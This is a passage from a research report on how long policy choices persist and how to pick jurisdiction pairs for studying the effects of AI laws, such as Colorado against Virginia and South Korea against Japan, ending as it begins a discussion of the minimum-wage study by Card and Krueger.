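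Business groups want more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. The attorney general's office kept the January date but said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules. The legislature has budgeted $46,190 for the attorney general's extra work in 2026–27, enough for two-fifths of a full-time position.

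A researcher therefore shouldn't expect a sharp change on 1 January. Some companies will have prepared during 2026, which would distort a comparison of that year with 2027, and others may wait until enforcement looks more likely. A baseline from before legislators introduced the first bill in April 2024 would avoid early preparation. But companies' use of AI has changed so much since then that the assumption of parallel trends would be hard to defend.

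California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law, as Zweifel-Keegan points out. A national employer that changes its hiring software then may be responding to California's rules, and may make the same change in Virginia. Smaller companies and non-profits offer a cleaner test, because California's rules exclude many of them and Colorado's law doesn't.

Colorado's attorney general must report on enforcement every January from 2028, but this requirement expires with the 60-day provision on 1 January 2030, so the act guarantees only two reports. The reports must include the number of lawsuits and opportunities to fix violations, but they need not measure how often AI systems discriminate.

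## How long early choices last

Colorado replaced its first AI law after two years, before any company had to comply with it, while Austria's ban on nuclear power is almost 48 years old. The table compares how long each of the four layers of durability had lasted in the seven pairs of places as of early December 2026.

| Pair | Rule | Administering body | Things built | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
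| Trams: Melbourne, Sydney | Melbourne never closed its network. Sydney partly reversed its closure after 36 years | Melbourne's Board: 64 years | Melbourne's tracks: still in use. Sydney's: gone by 1961 | Network size: still large. Travel habits: unknown |
| Telecoms: New Zealand, Australia | No specialist regulator in New Zealand: about 12 years | Australia's AUSTEL: under 10 years | Optus's cable network: a later government paid to move customers off it | Competition: small even in the 1990s. Prices: unclear |
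| Nuclear power: Austria, Switzerland | Austria's ban: almost 48 years so far | The ban needed none | Austria's plant: never ran. Four Swiss reactors: still running | Nuclear share of electricity: still large |
| Unlawful posts: Germany, Austria | NetzDG's main duties: about 6 years, then similar EU rules | EU enforcement largely replaced Germany's | Complaint channels: still required under EU law | Hateful tweets: measured for 18 months |
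| Driverless cars: Arizona, California | Arizona's policy: 11 years so far. California's permits: 12 | California's DMV: still issues permits | Test cars: easy to move across the border | Public rides: about 20 months. Freight: still there |
| ChatGPT: Italy, its neighbours | Four weeks | The Garante: older than the order, still active | Age check and privacy options: some offered across Europe | Disputed |
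| AI discrimination: Colorado, Virginia, Connecticut | Colorado's 2024 act: two years, never applied | Attorney general's office: older than the act, still active | Little evidence of any | None from compliance |

If a policy is still in force, its age is only a minimum for how long it will last. Arizona's permissive policy has lasted 11 years, but New Zealand's light-handed approach to telecoms was also 11 years old in 2000, a year before parliament replaced it.

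Physical equipment lasted longest. Melbourne still has its tram tracks, although the Board that defended them is gone, and Switzerland's remaining reactors kept running through decades of votes on nuclear power. But heavy investment did not prevent the abandonment of Sydney's trams, Optus's cable network or Austria's power station. Governments find it easier to abandon expensive equipment when it is worn out or has never been used. The administering bodies mattered less than one might expect. Australia, for example, kept regulating telecoms after it closed AUSTEL.

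### Following 800 close votes

Seven cases are too few to show how often early choices last. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff assembled data on more than 800 policies on which US states have held close referendums since 1900. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, passing a referendum made the policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later.

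Freitas-Groff used a *regression discontinuity*, a method that compares cases just above and just below a threshold. Here the threshold is the share of the vote that a measure needs to pass, usually 50%, and every result was within 2.5 percentage points of it. A measure with 50.4% of the vote and one with 49.6% had almost the same support, but only one became law. If narrow winners and narrow losers were otherwise alike, then for any number of years after the vote:

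effect of passing = share of narrow winners in force − share of narrow losers in force

Researchers usually fit a line to the outcomes on each side of the threshold and measure the gap between the two lines at the threshold. This corrects for winners having been slightly more popular than losers. The method would fail if campaigners could reliably push a vote just past the threshold, but few people could control a statewide vote that precisely.

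After 100 years, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers, which had passed at a later attempt. Survival alone therefore exaggerates what the original vote achieved. Of 100 narrow winners, about 80 are in force a century later, but about 40 would probably have been in force even if they had lost. Only half of the survivors owe their place to the vote. (This assumes that defeat never helped a policy, for example by rousing its supporters.)

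Immediately after the vote the gap is close to 100 points, because only the winning proposals become law. It shrinks to a little over 40 points in the first 20 years, mainly because many losing proposals pass within a few years or decades, and then barely changes. If it had kept shrinking by the same proportion every 20 years, it would have been only one or two points after a century. A policy that is still in place after 20 years is therefore much more likely to last than a new one, but no AI law is anywhere near that old.

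Freitas-Groff thinks that passing the average policy keeps it in force for at least 100 years longer than it would otherwise have been. He notes that charities often assume a successful campaign brings a policy forward by only about five years. His estimate requires extrapolating beyond his data, and a policy can stop mattering long before anyone repeals it.

Narrowly defeated proposals also return in local politics. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applied the same method to local referendums on land conservation. Municipalities where a measure narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums on average than those where one narrowly passed, and approved about 0.28 more, or roughly one extra approval for every three or four narrow defeats.

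### Why the votes had lasting effects

Freitas-Groff argues that these choices last because people stop paying attention. A policy tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and few people care enough to campaign to repeal a policy that passed or revive one that failed. The original result therefore stands, even if most voters would now choose differently.

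Pierson emphasised a different mechanism, in which a policy creates groups that benefit from it and then defend it. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies increased their own support over time or changed voters' minds. A law can apparently last for a century without becoming more popular or harder to reverse, as long as nobody puts it back on the agenda.

Freitas-Groff rated each policy's importance and used official forecasts of its effect on public finances. Neither made a difference to persistence, which suggests that the surviving laws are not simply too trivial to repeal. Dropping policies that had arguably become obsolete made the estimated effect larger. The pattern was similar across policy topics and for left-wing and right-wing measures. Smaller samples of state laws, Acts of Congress and referendums in other countries gave similar results over shorter periods.

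Policies persisted less when they received more news coverage before the election or directly affected more people. Persistence also seemed weaker where politicians could compromise on an intermediate version. For example, a tax can be set at any rate, and bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. These differences were modest, and the evidence on compromise rests partly on interpretation of individual cases.

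A larger uncertainty is whether results from close votes apply to lopsided ones. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025), a study of referendums on school spending, found that narrow approvals raised local house prices, but that places with decisive results may differ from places with close ones, so the effect there could be smaller or even negative. Freitas-Groff's simulations suggest that the effect on persistence after a century is about a quarter smaller for measures with more than 55% support, since popular measures would probably have passed eventually. Colorado's legislature passed its 2024 act by a wide margin, so estimates from near-ties may not apply to it.

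### Which of the seven cases fit

Austria's narrow No has lasted, which fits the result, but the plant remained a political issue until Chernobyl. The requirement for a two-thirds majority, and later the competition between parties to oppose nuclear power, therefore explain more than inattention does. Freitas-Groff's data only weakly support the idea that supermajority requirements generally protect a policy. Repeal looked slightly less common in states that required more than a simple majority, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

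Switzerland looks more like one of the exceptions. Nuclear power was always in the news there, and politicians could choose from many intermediate positions, such as a temporary moratorium.

Inattention better explains why Melbourne kept its trams. For much of the 1950s and 1960s, nobody in authority made a firm decision about them, and they kept running. In New Zealand, by contrast, Clear and Telecom had money at stake every month, so access remained an issue, and the price was easy to adjust. But the guarantee of free local calls, which affected nearly every household, outlasted the rest of the settlement. Attention may make a policy less likely to last when the people who notice it want change, but can help preserve it when they would notice its loss.

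Colorado fits well because businesses, legislators and the governor argued about the act from the day he signed it, and its deadlines, exemptions and duties were all open to bargaining. Connecticut is a good example of the losing side trying again and partly succeeding, since the state passed a narrower AI law in 2026 after two bills failed. Arizona fits less well. The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car drew worldwide attention to the state's policy, but the legislature still wrote much of it into law three years later.

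How long Germany's NetzDG lasted depends on what counts as the same policy. Freitas-Groff treated a policy as in force if some version of it was, and by that standard NetzDG's main ideas are still in force through the EU's Digital Services Act. If only the national statute counts, NetzDG lasted six years. Italy's order is a poor test of how long choices last by either standard, because the Garante meant it to end once OpenAI complied.

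This test is loose, because a theory that allows for attention, bargaining and voting rules is flexible enough to explain most of seven outcomes after the fact.

### Mobile phones and the end of a technology

An early choice may last only as long as the technology it was made for. Mobile phones allow a better test of this than trams or power stations, because the industry has replaced its networks about once a decade. Each generation (1G, 2G and so on) needed a technical standard, which handsets and masts must share to communicate.

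As Gandal, Salant and Waverman explain in *Standards in wireless telephone networks*, from 1994 Europe mandated a single 2G standard, GSM, while American regulators let each operator choose. The table shows the main standards in each generation.

| Generation | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1G (analogue) | Several | One, AMPS |
| 2G | One, GSM | GSM, TDMA, CDMA and iDEN |
| 3G | One, WCDMA | WCDMA and CDMA2000 |
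| 4G | One, LTE | LTE, after a brief rivalry with WiMAX |

In the early 1980s, the American regulator approved one uniform standard for 1G, while European countries used several. Neither choice survived the change to 2G, when the two sides swapped positions.

The 2G difference survived one change of technology. American operators that had chosen CDMA could upgrade to CDMA2000 in steps, reusing much of their equipment, so the split continued into 3G. It ended with 4G, which required a new radio system whichever standard an operator had used before. Verizon, the largest American CDMA operator, launched LTE in December 2010, a year after the first LTE services opened in Stockholm and Oslo. The difference therefore lasted only while an operator's old equipment made one version of the new technology cheaper to adopt. Verizon kept its CDMA network running until the end of 2022, 12 years after launching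 LTE.

Europe's mandate probably helped early adoption. Estimates across countries suggest that a single standard brought 2G services to market sooner and helped them spread faster, although operators that shared a standard competed less aggressively on price. Comparing Europe directly with the United States is harder to interpret because Americans usually paid to receive mobile calls and had cheap or free local calls on landlines, either of which could have made mobile phones less attractive.

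The American approach had a different advantage. Cabral and Salant (2014), in *Evolving technologies and standards regulation*, argue that a single standard weakens the incentive to invest in research, because each firm benefits from improvements that others pay for. Their argument is theoretical, but the history of CDMA is consistent with it. GSM has callers on the same frequency take turns in tiny slots of time, while CDMA lets them transmit at once and separates their calls by code, which can fit more calls into the same spectrum. American operators could try CDMA in the 1990s because nobody had ruled it out. Europe then mandated a form of CDMA, Wideband CDMA, for 3G, so it gained from an experiment that its own rule would have prevented. This spillover would make the drawbacks of Europe's mandate look smaller than they were.

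A much older pair, Britain and France after the fall of the Roman Empire, suggests that the destruction of what was already built can matter more than the arrival of something new. Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, a survey of research on the lasting effects of history, describes work by Michaels and Rauch on the two countries' towns. Britain's towns collapsed, and when towns grew again in the Middle Ages, they were more likely to be in places ships could reach. French towns never disappeared, so many stayed on Roman sites with poor access to water. They stayed there for a thousand years without anyone having to defend the choice of site, because moving was always costly for whoever went first.

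### Remembered successes and misleading maps

The seven cases have a selection problem, because people remember choices that lasted. Melbourne's trams are famous because they are still running, while a city that kept its trams ten years longer and then closed them attracts less interest. Freitas-Groff avoided much of this problem by starting with the votes and tracing every policy, remembered or not. His data still leave out ideas that never reached the ballot.

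Academic research on persistence has a similar problem. Voth, who defends the field, accepts that studies finding no lasting effect hardly appear in it. He suggests that witch trials could plausibly have shaped attitudes to women for centuries, but he knows of no paper that shows this, perhaps because there is no link. Researchers who tested 20 historical events against 10 modern outcomes would run 200 tests and could expect about 10 significant results by chance.

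The economist Morgan Kelly raised a more technical objection. Most persistence studies compare a map of something in the past, such as medieval pogroms, with a map of something more recent, such as votes for the Nazis. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so data on 250 towns provide much less independent information than 250 coin tosses. If both maps have high values in the north, they will appear closely related even if they aren't.

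In *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly (2019) tested this by replacing variables in 28 published studies with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. More than a third of the time, the noise explained the outcome better than some historical variables whose results had appeared to have only a one-in-a-million probability of arising by chance. The same problem can arise with any data from neighbouring places. *Recent developments in spatial econometrics* (2026) describes a proof by Müller and Watson that strongly related neighbours can produce false regression results, much as trends over time are known to do.

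Voth replied that Kelly had tested the first and simplest analysis in each paper, which authors usually include only as a starting point. His main example was Becker and Woessmann's study linking Protestantism to more education in nineteenth-century Prussia. Noise beat the real variable 56% of the time in their simplest analysis, but only 1% of the time once Voth included all their controls, which meant comparing counties within the same district. He added that Timothy Conley's standard correction for related neighbours was sufficient.

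Conley then joined Kelly to write a new version of the critique, *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024). It used analyses with full controls, which answers Voth's main complaint. They first simulated 250 towns with two unrelated variables. The *t-statistic*, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error, should exceed 2 in about 5% of such tests. Without a correction, it exceeded 2 in 38% of them and 4 in 8%. Conley's earlier correction helped but still produced far too many false results when neighbouring towns were very similar.

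Conley and Kelly then re-examined 30 persistence studies with a stricter method that removes broad geographical trends and treats large regions, usually four of them, as the independent units. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. Most of the original papers had reported results significant at the 0.1% level or better. In two-thirds of the studies, the effect was reversed in at least one region.

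The other 26 effects may still be real. Four large regions contain little information, so the test could easily miss a real effect, and Conley and Kelly say the data can't settle the matter. But the exchange leaves the case for persistence over centuries much weaker than the original papers suggested, and Voth's example of Prussia is too narrow to restore it.

Freitas-Groff's estimate is less vulnerable to this criticism because it compares proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, instead of one region with another. But several states often vote on the same idea within a few years, and these related votes could make the estimate look more precise than it is. The nuclear cases also aren't three independent confirmations that such decisions last. Austria, Denmark and Italy all turned away from nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, but Austria and Italy both reacted to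 Chernobyl.

Even a real effect may apply only to some places. *LATE for History* (Bisin and Moro, 2021) points out that the countries that gain most from an institution may be the most likely to adopt it. Suppose a regulator would add 2% to income in five countries and nothing in five others, and a historical accident leads only the first five to create one. A study based on that accident would find an effect of 2%, although the average effect across all ten is 1%. The same applies to durability, because the places where an institution works well may also be the places that keep it.

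A lasting difference can also predate the choice that supposedly caused it. Researchers have often treated the division of Germany after 1945 as a natural experiment in the effects of communism. Voth cites evidence that the east already had lower church attendance, more working women and more Communist voters than the west before the war. Communist rule may have preserved or widened those differences without creating them.

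Finally, an effect can disappear and return. Voth describes a study of Austrian towns that Ottoman armies attacked in 1529 and 1683. For most of the twentieth century these towns were no more right-wing than others, but they moved towards the far-right FPÖ after the party began campaigning in 2005 against Turkish membership of the EU. The shift is better explained by politicians drawing attention to an old grievance than by continuous hostility, which fits Freitas-Groff's view that attention matters more than the passage of time. A researcher with only recent election results would instead infer that the hostility had lasted for almost 500 years.

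### What could make an AI rule last

Evidence from other policies suggests that an AI rule is more likely to last if public attention falls after its adoption and if legislators can't easily bargain over its terms. Current AI rules do badly on both counts, because political interest in AI has been growing and most of these rules contain dates, thresholds and exemptions that are easy to change. A narrower rule on a subject that draws little attention might last longer, but nobody has yet followed enough AI laws for long enough to check.

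The idea that early choices last longer when there is a high legal barrier to reversing them has good support from one case, Austria in 1985, but little from the statistics. No AI rule in the seven cases has such a barrier. Arizona's move from an executive order to a statute created a much weaker one, since the legislature can repeal a statute by a simple majority.

The idea that AI rules will become hard to change because of what companies build to comply with them is mostly conjecture. Tram tracks and reactors lasted because they were expensive, fixed in place and still useful. Companies can truck test cars elsewhere, and compliance software may be cheap to rewrite, especially now that AI can do much of the work. NetzDG's complaint channels stayed useful under EU law only because the EU chose similar duties. Data centres are closer to power stations in cost and permanence, but none of the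 three AI comparisons concerned rules about building them.

It is also uncertain whether rapid technical change will make AI rules short-lived. Europe's GSM mandate named one technology and lost its importance when operators adopted newer ones. Section 230 does not refer to how a website works, and its core has survived for 30 years while online services changed almost completely. Writing AI rules about uses and harms instead of particular kinds of model may therefore help them survive technical change, but it does not protect them from political opposition. Colorado's 2024 act was written this way, covering decisions on jobs, loans and housing, and it lasted two years.

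## Choosing AI governance comparisons

Researchers will need decades to learn how long today's AI rules last, but they have to choose soon which places to follow, because some of the data will be impossible to collect later. Most pairs of places can't support a claim about cause and effect, and researchers can often identify those pairs in a few days of reading, before paying for any data. The table gives seven steps, with the quickest checks mostly first.

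| Step | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the policy and the outcome | Write one sentence with the duty, who must perform it, the start date and the number it should change | Two careful readers disagree about who must comply |
| 2. Find out why the places chose differently | Read the official reasons and the debate | The outcome, or something that affects it, prompted the policy |
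| 3. Check that they moved alike beforehand | Plot the outcome in both places before anyone expected the policy | The gap was already changing about as fast as the policy might change it |
| 4. Confirm that the rule was in force and enforced | Find the first date anyone had to comply, and the first inspection, order or fine | Organisations behave as they did before |
| 5. Check whether firms or users can move, evade the rule or apply it everywhere | Open the same product from both places, and trace where firms went | The product is identical in both, or firms missing from one place turn up in the other |
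| 6. Confirm that both places measure the outcome alike | Compare definitions, questions and who collects the data | The policy created the data, or a definition changed |
| 7. Record the plan before seeing results | Publish a dated plan | The main result is not in the plan |

South Korea and Japan are a good pair to try the steps on. They passed national AI laws about five months apart, South Korea's AI Basic Act in December 2024 and Japan's AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Korean law gives companies a list of duties, while the Japanese one requires very little of them.

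### Defining the policy and finding its cause

The question "Does AI regulation slow adoption?" is too vague to test. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) points out that people use "AI regulation" for both the EU's AI Act, which carries fines, and a British approach with no binding requirements. The paper sorts AI rules by eleven criteria, including whether a rule has become law, how officials enforce it and what the sanctions are.

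A testable version for South Korea might read, "From 22 January 2026, companies that offer generative AI must tell users so, and more AI services should display a notice in Korean." Even then, it can be hard to establish who must comply. In a ZDNet Korea report, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), the lawyer Kang Ji-won raises the problem that a lender that screens applicants with its own software could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duty to tell applicants about the software. A study that counted such lenders as treated might be wrong about a large part of its sample.

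The Korean act also combines support for the AI industry with duties. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that lawmakers describe 80–90% of the act as promoting the industry rather than restricting it. If AI use rises, comparing countries can't separate the effect of the support from the effect of the duties.

Japan has a more serious problem at the second step. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the law was a direct response to low AI adoption and investment, so the outcome helped cause the policy. A country that acts when its adoption is unusually low may catch up with or without a law, but in a comparison the recovery would look like an effect of the law.

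Two jurisdictions make a better comparison when their rules differ for a reason unrelated to the outcome, such as a narrow vote or a legislative session that ran out of time. Jurisdictions with different political systems make some of the worst comparisons. *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, 2023) uses the word "experiments" for the EU's single broad law and China's separate rules for particular kinds of algorithm. The essay is useful on how to draft rules, but China's rules also serve to control information, and nobody could separate their effects from those of the government that wrote them.

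### Earlier trends and real enforcement

The figures on AI use in South Korea and Japan show how easily a study could go wrong at the third step. Bloomingbit's *South Korea Leads World in Speed of AI Adoption, Microsoft Report Shows* reports estimated user growth of 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan between June 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The Korean act was in force for only about the last ten weeks of that period. Someone comparing mid-2025 with early 2026 might credit the act with growth that mostly came before it took effect.

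A clean baseline would have to end before South Korea passed its act in December 2024, because companies could start preparing then, as they could in Colorado after its act passed. ChatGPT had been out for only two years, so there is little trend to check. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) attributes part of Asia's growth to models that work better in Asian languages. If models improved at Korean in one release and Japanese in another, AI use in the two countries would diverge regardless of their laws.

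Enforcement is the pair's biggest weakness for now. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* says the Korean science ministry is deferring most fines and investigations for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. IAPP quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Lee says the ministry might extend the grace period beyond January 2027. The largest possible fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

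Japan's act has no penalties. It requires companies only to "endeavor to cooperate" with the government, although officials can advise them and may be able to name those that seriously infringe people's rights. Comparing the pair in 2026 therefore mostly meant comparing a law whose fines were on hold with a law that had no fines.

Companies may comply even if none has been fined, since a notice is easy to add and some companies follow any law that applies to them. It is better to check compliance directly, for example by opening the same 50 AI services from Seoul every month and recording which of them display the notice. If the share doesn't rise, the duty has not changed what companies do, and there is little point in looking for its effects on users.

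The rule also has to stay the same for long enough to study. From 21 July 2026, South Korea's public bodies had to consider AI products first when buying, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). This requirement could raise adoption by itself. The government is also rewriting its guidelines on which systems count as "high-impact" AI and therefore have extra duties. 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) reports that it aims to publish them between January and mid-2027. A simple comparison of 2025 with 2027 would mix the effects of all these changes.

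### The Brussels and California effects

Companies can respond to different rules by moving to the place with the most convenient ones, which economists call *regulatory arbitrage*, or by following the strictest rule everywhere. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that companies and governments will have to trade off arbitrage against fragmentation, in which every place has its own rules. Comparing two places usually overstates a rule's effect when companies move between them, as the test cars in Arizona and California showed, and hides the effect when companies follow the strictest rule in both.

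The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term *Brussels effect* in 2012 for the EU's influence on companies and governments outside it. The EU is too large a market for most global companies to leave. If making a separate product for Europe costs more than selling a single strict version, they follow the EU's rule everywhere. Some then ask their own governments to impose the same rule on local competitors, so it can spread through legislation as well as products.

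In the 1990s, the political scientist David Vogel used the term *California effect* for the way strict rules in a large, rich market can raise standards elsewhere. California set its own limits on car emissions, and other states later adopted them. Carmakers that already built cleaner cars for California had less reason to object.

Suppose a rule changes an outcome by *E* where it applies, and a share *s* of that change also reaches the comparison place. Difference-in-differences then gives:

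measured effect = *E* − *sE* = (1 − *s*)*E*

For example, suppose a rule prevents 10 harmful chatbot replies per 10,000 in one state. If the company makes 80% of the improvement in other states too, comparing the states gives an estimated effect of 2 per 10,000. If it makes the full improvement everywhere, the estimate is zero, the same as for a rule that had no effect. Adding more comparison places doesn't help, because the product has changed in those too.

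Researchers can instead compare companies that serve the same jurisdiction. For example, South Korea requires some foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, including those with at least a million daily users there. A company with 1.1 million daily users has this duty, while one with 900,000 may not. But very few companies will be that close to the threshold, and some may try to stay below it.

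Researchers can also treat the spread of the rule as the outcome, by recording when each company changed its product in each country and whether the change came before or after the rule took effect. This can show that a rule spread, but not whether it did any good.

### Measurements and advance plans

Two recent figures for Japanese companies show why the sixth step matters. A government white paper found that 86.4% of companies used generative AI in 2025, according to MLex's *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026). Kyodo News' *Over 60% of Japanese firms with more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports a share of 34.5%, from a March 2026 survey of 10,312 businesses.

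The mix of large and small companies probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it. Even among companies with more than 1,000 employees, the second survey found a rate of only 63.6%. The surveys must also have differed in some other way, such as the wording of the question. A study that used one kind of survey for Japan and the other for South Korea could easily find a difference of 50 percentage points that had nothing to do with policy.

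Microsoft (2026) avoids this problem by using one method for every country. It counts people who used a generative AI product, based on data from Microsoft's own software, and adjusts for national differences such as which devices people own. Difference-in-differences removes an error in this adjustment if the error is the same every year, but not if it grows over time, as it could if people in one country switch from computers to phones faster than the adjustment assumes.

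The plan in the last step should list the places, the main outcome, the baseline, the end date and the result that would count against the researcher's theory. It should also include the conditions for dropping the pair, such as finding that a company applies the rule everywhere, because planning ahead can't fix a bad comparison. A single event can produce many estimates, as Italy's ChatGPT ban did, and without a plan researchers may be tempted to emphasise the one that stands out. Laws usually have a start date months ahead, so researchers have less excuse for skipping this step than they do with sudden orders like Italy's.

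### What a staggered release can show

When a company releases a product in some countries before others, researchers can compare the two groups even if no country has passed a new law. Until the later countries get the product, they show what would have happened in the earlier ones without it.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses the staggered release of an AI tool on Change.org, a petition website, as a natural experiment. The tool drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. The United States, Britain and Canada had full access from 2 October 2023, and Australia got it eleven weeks later. The website had previously worked in much the same way in all four countries. People in all four could also use ChatGPT, so the effects of general AI use should largely cancel out in the comparison.

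The study compared those eleven weeks with the 65 weeks before the company began testing the tool. It left out the 26 weeks of testing because the researchers did not know which users had access. Petition lengths and success rates had followed similar trends in Australia and the other countries before the tool arrived.

The tool lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, from 110, and made petitions more alike. Independent raters considered petitions from the period with AI access better written and more persuasive. But the share that received a comment within 30 days, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main measure of success, fell by 2.5 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3, and it may be wider because the study covered only four countries. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the tool could have done some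 harm or a little good.

The researchers followed their own tests even when that meant giving up a result. The number of people writing petitions had moved differently in Australia before the release, so they compared the actual number with a forecast instead of using difference-in-differences, and found no clear change. They also said they had not originally planned to analyze how alike petitions became.

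The check on people who wrote two petitions is less convincing. Among those who gained access to the tool between the two, the odds of receiving a comment were 25% lower for the second petition. The odds also fell by about 18% among people who wrote both without the tool, although that fall could be due to chance. The two figures are too close to show that AI reduced the odds of receiving a comment.

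Staggered releases have their own weakness, because the company chooses which jurisdictions get the product first. If it starts where it expects the product to do best, the estimate will be too favourable. The comparison also measures the effect of the product rather than of a law, unless a law caused the delay.

Governments could use the same design. Lee recommends that South Korea phase in enforcement instead of extending the grace period. If the ministry chose at random which industries to inspect first, the industries not yet inspected would be a far better comparison than Japan. This need not cost much more, since a ministry with few inspectors can't inspect every industry at once anyway.

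### Five comparisons available in late 2026

The ranking below reflects how likely each comparison is to support a causal claim within a few years, not how important the subject is.

| Rank | Comparison | Question it could answer | Main weakness | Data to collect now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI products released later in the EU than in the UK | What do people lose or avoid when a product arrives months late? | People can use similar products while they wait | Release dates and features by country, and monthly measures of work |
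| 2 | State rules on chatbots and children | Do the rules change how children use chatbots? | Companies may apply one state's rules nationwide | Monthly tests of chatbots from different states, and repeated surveys of teenagers |
| 3 | Local votes on data centres, November 2026 | Do restrictions change where companies build, and what do towns gain or lose? | Almost every vote went the same way | Certified vote counts, and building applications from before the votes |
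| 4 | South Korea and Japan | Do disclosure duties change what companies tell users? | South Korea has deferred most enforcement | Monthly checks for AI notices in both countries |
| 5 | Frontier-developer laws in California, New York and Illinois, against other states | Do required safety protocols and audits change what developers do? | Developers offer the same models in every state | Dated copies of each developer's protocols, audits and incident reports |

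Late European releases rank first because the difference in access is easy to verify and recurs. Google, for example, opened its chatbot Bard to people in the UK in March 2023 and in the EU that July. A researcher can write a plan now, apply it to the next delayed product and later combine results from several releases. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland would be a better match than the UK and France because they share a language and a land border, although some people live on one side and work on the other.

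These releases are less useful for judging EU law. Companies probably delay the products that raise the most legal problems, so the results may not apply to other products. Lancieri also points out that companies act strategically. A company that wants weaker rules has a reason to blame the rules for a delay that was partly technical. Researchers would need separate evidence, such as correspondence with regulators, to attribute the delay to the law.

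### Chatbot rules and data centre votes

Chatbot rules give researchers more states to compare. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that a growing number of states, led by both parties, restrict how chatbots can interact with people, especially children. Because both parties are represented, researchers are less likely to mistake the effect of a state's politics for the effect of its rules. The White House has also said that its campaign against state AI laws does not target those that protect children, so federal pressure should confound these comparisons less than it did for Colorado.

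Researchers should first find out whether a chatbot behaves differently in different states. They could set up identical test accounts in a state with a rule and in one without, and send both the same messages every month. If the answers and age checks are the same, the comparison fails at the fifth step and there is no need to pay for a survey. Children may also get around the rules by lying about their age, so the estimate would include the effect of evasion, as it did for Italy's ban.

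Anthropic publishes data on the use of its chatbot, Claude, in every US state. Claude is only for adults, so the data can't show how a rule about children affected them, but it could help check for other causes. Such a rule should have little effect on adults, so a sudden change in adult use at the same time would suggest that something besides the rule was affecting use.

The local votes on data centres in November 2026 are poorly suited to the regression discontinuity method that Freitas-Groff used for state referendums. The method needs narrow results on both sides of the threshold, and nearly all of these votes went the same way.

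Vote margins are still worth collecting. A town that passed a restriction with 51% of the vote might easily have gone the other way, so researchers could compare it with similar towns that held no vote. Developers would probably have avoided a town that passed one with 75% even without the restriction, because local hostility was so strong. Future votes may add some narrow defeats, which could make this comparison the best of the five.

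Measures that restrict construction in different ways don't belong in the same analysis. Electricity prices are a poor outcome to compare, because a utility often charges the same rates across a large area, and a town that keeps a data centre out may still help pay for one nearby. Building permits and local tax revenue are better, but a developer turned away by one town may build in the next, and the comparison would then count the move twice, as it did with test cars.

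### National laws and frontier developers

South Korea and Japan rank fourth because only a narrow question about notices remains after the seven steps. The grace period could still help researchers separate the effect of the law from the effect of enforcing it. If the ministry starts to impose fines in 2027, they could compare a year in which the duty existed with little enforcement with the later period in which it was enforced, provided that somebody recorded what companies did in 2026.

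Early preparation may also have been limited. Lee cites a December 2025 survey in which 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. Start-ups that wanted a delay had a reason to say they were unready, but the figure suggests that firms still had many changes to make when the act took effect.

The laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, may be the most important of the five and are the hardest to study by comparing places. ABC News reports that California and New York require these companies to write protocols to prevent catastrophes such as biological attacks or large-scale hacks. A bill that reached the governor of Illinois in June 2026 added an independent audit of whether companies follow their own policies. A developer is unlikely to train a safer model for Illinois than for Ohio, so people in both states get the same protection,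 if any.

Catastrophes are also too rare to serve as the outcome. If none happens in any state over five years, the difference between states is zero whether the laws work or not. More frequent events would be more informative, such as a developer missing a deadline in its own protocol or releasing a model before finishing the promised tests.

The best available comparison is between developers large enough for the laws to cover and slightly smaller ones. It is still weak because the largest developers differ from the rest in money, staff and public attention, and some published protocols before any state required them. Companies can also revise their protocols at any time, so without dated copies nobody will be able to tell which promises came before the laws.

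## Measuring an effect with few jurisdictions

A researcher may be unable to tell a policy's effect from chance, even with a well-chosen pair of places. The difference in outcomes between the two places can change for reasons unrelated to the policy, and surveying more people doesn't remove this variation. Precision depends mostly on the number of places and years studied, and so far there are few of either for AI laws.

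### Thousands of people, two observations

In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania's stayed at $4.25. *Minimum Wages and Employment* (Card and Krueger, 1993) surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase to find out whether it reduced employment. Employment in the New Jersey restaurants rose by 13% relative to those in Pennsylvania.

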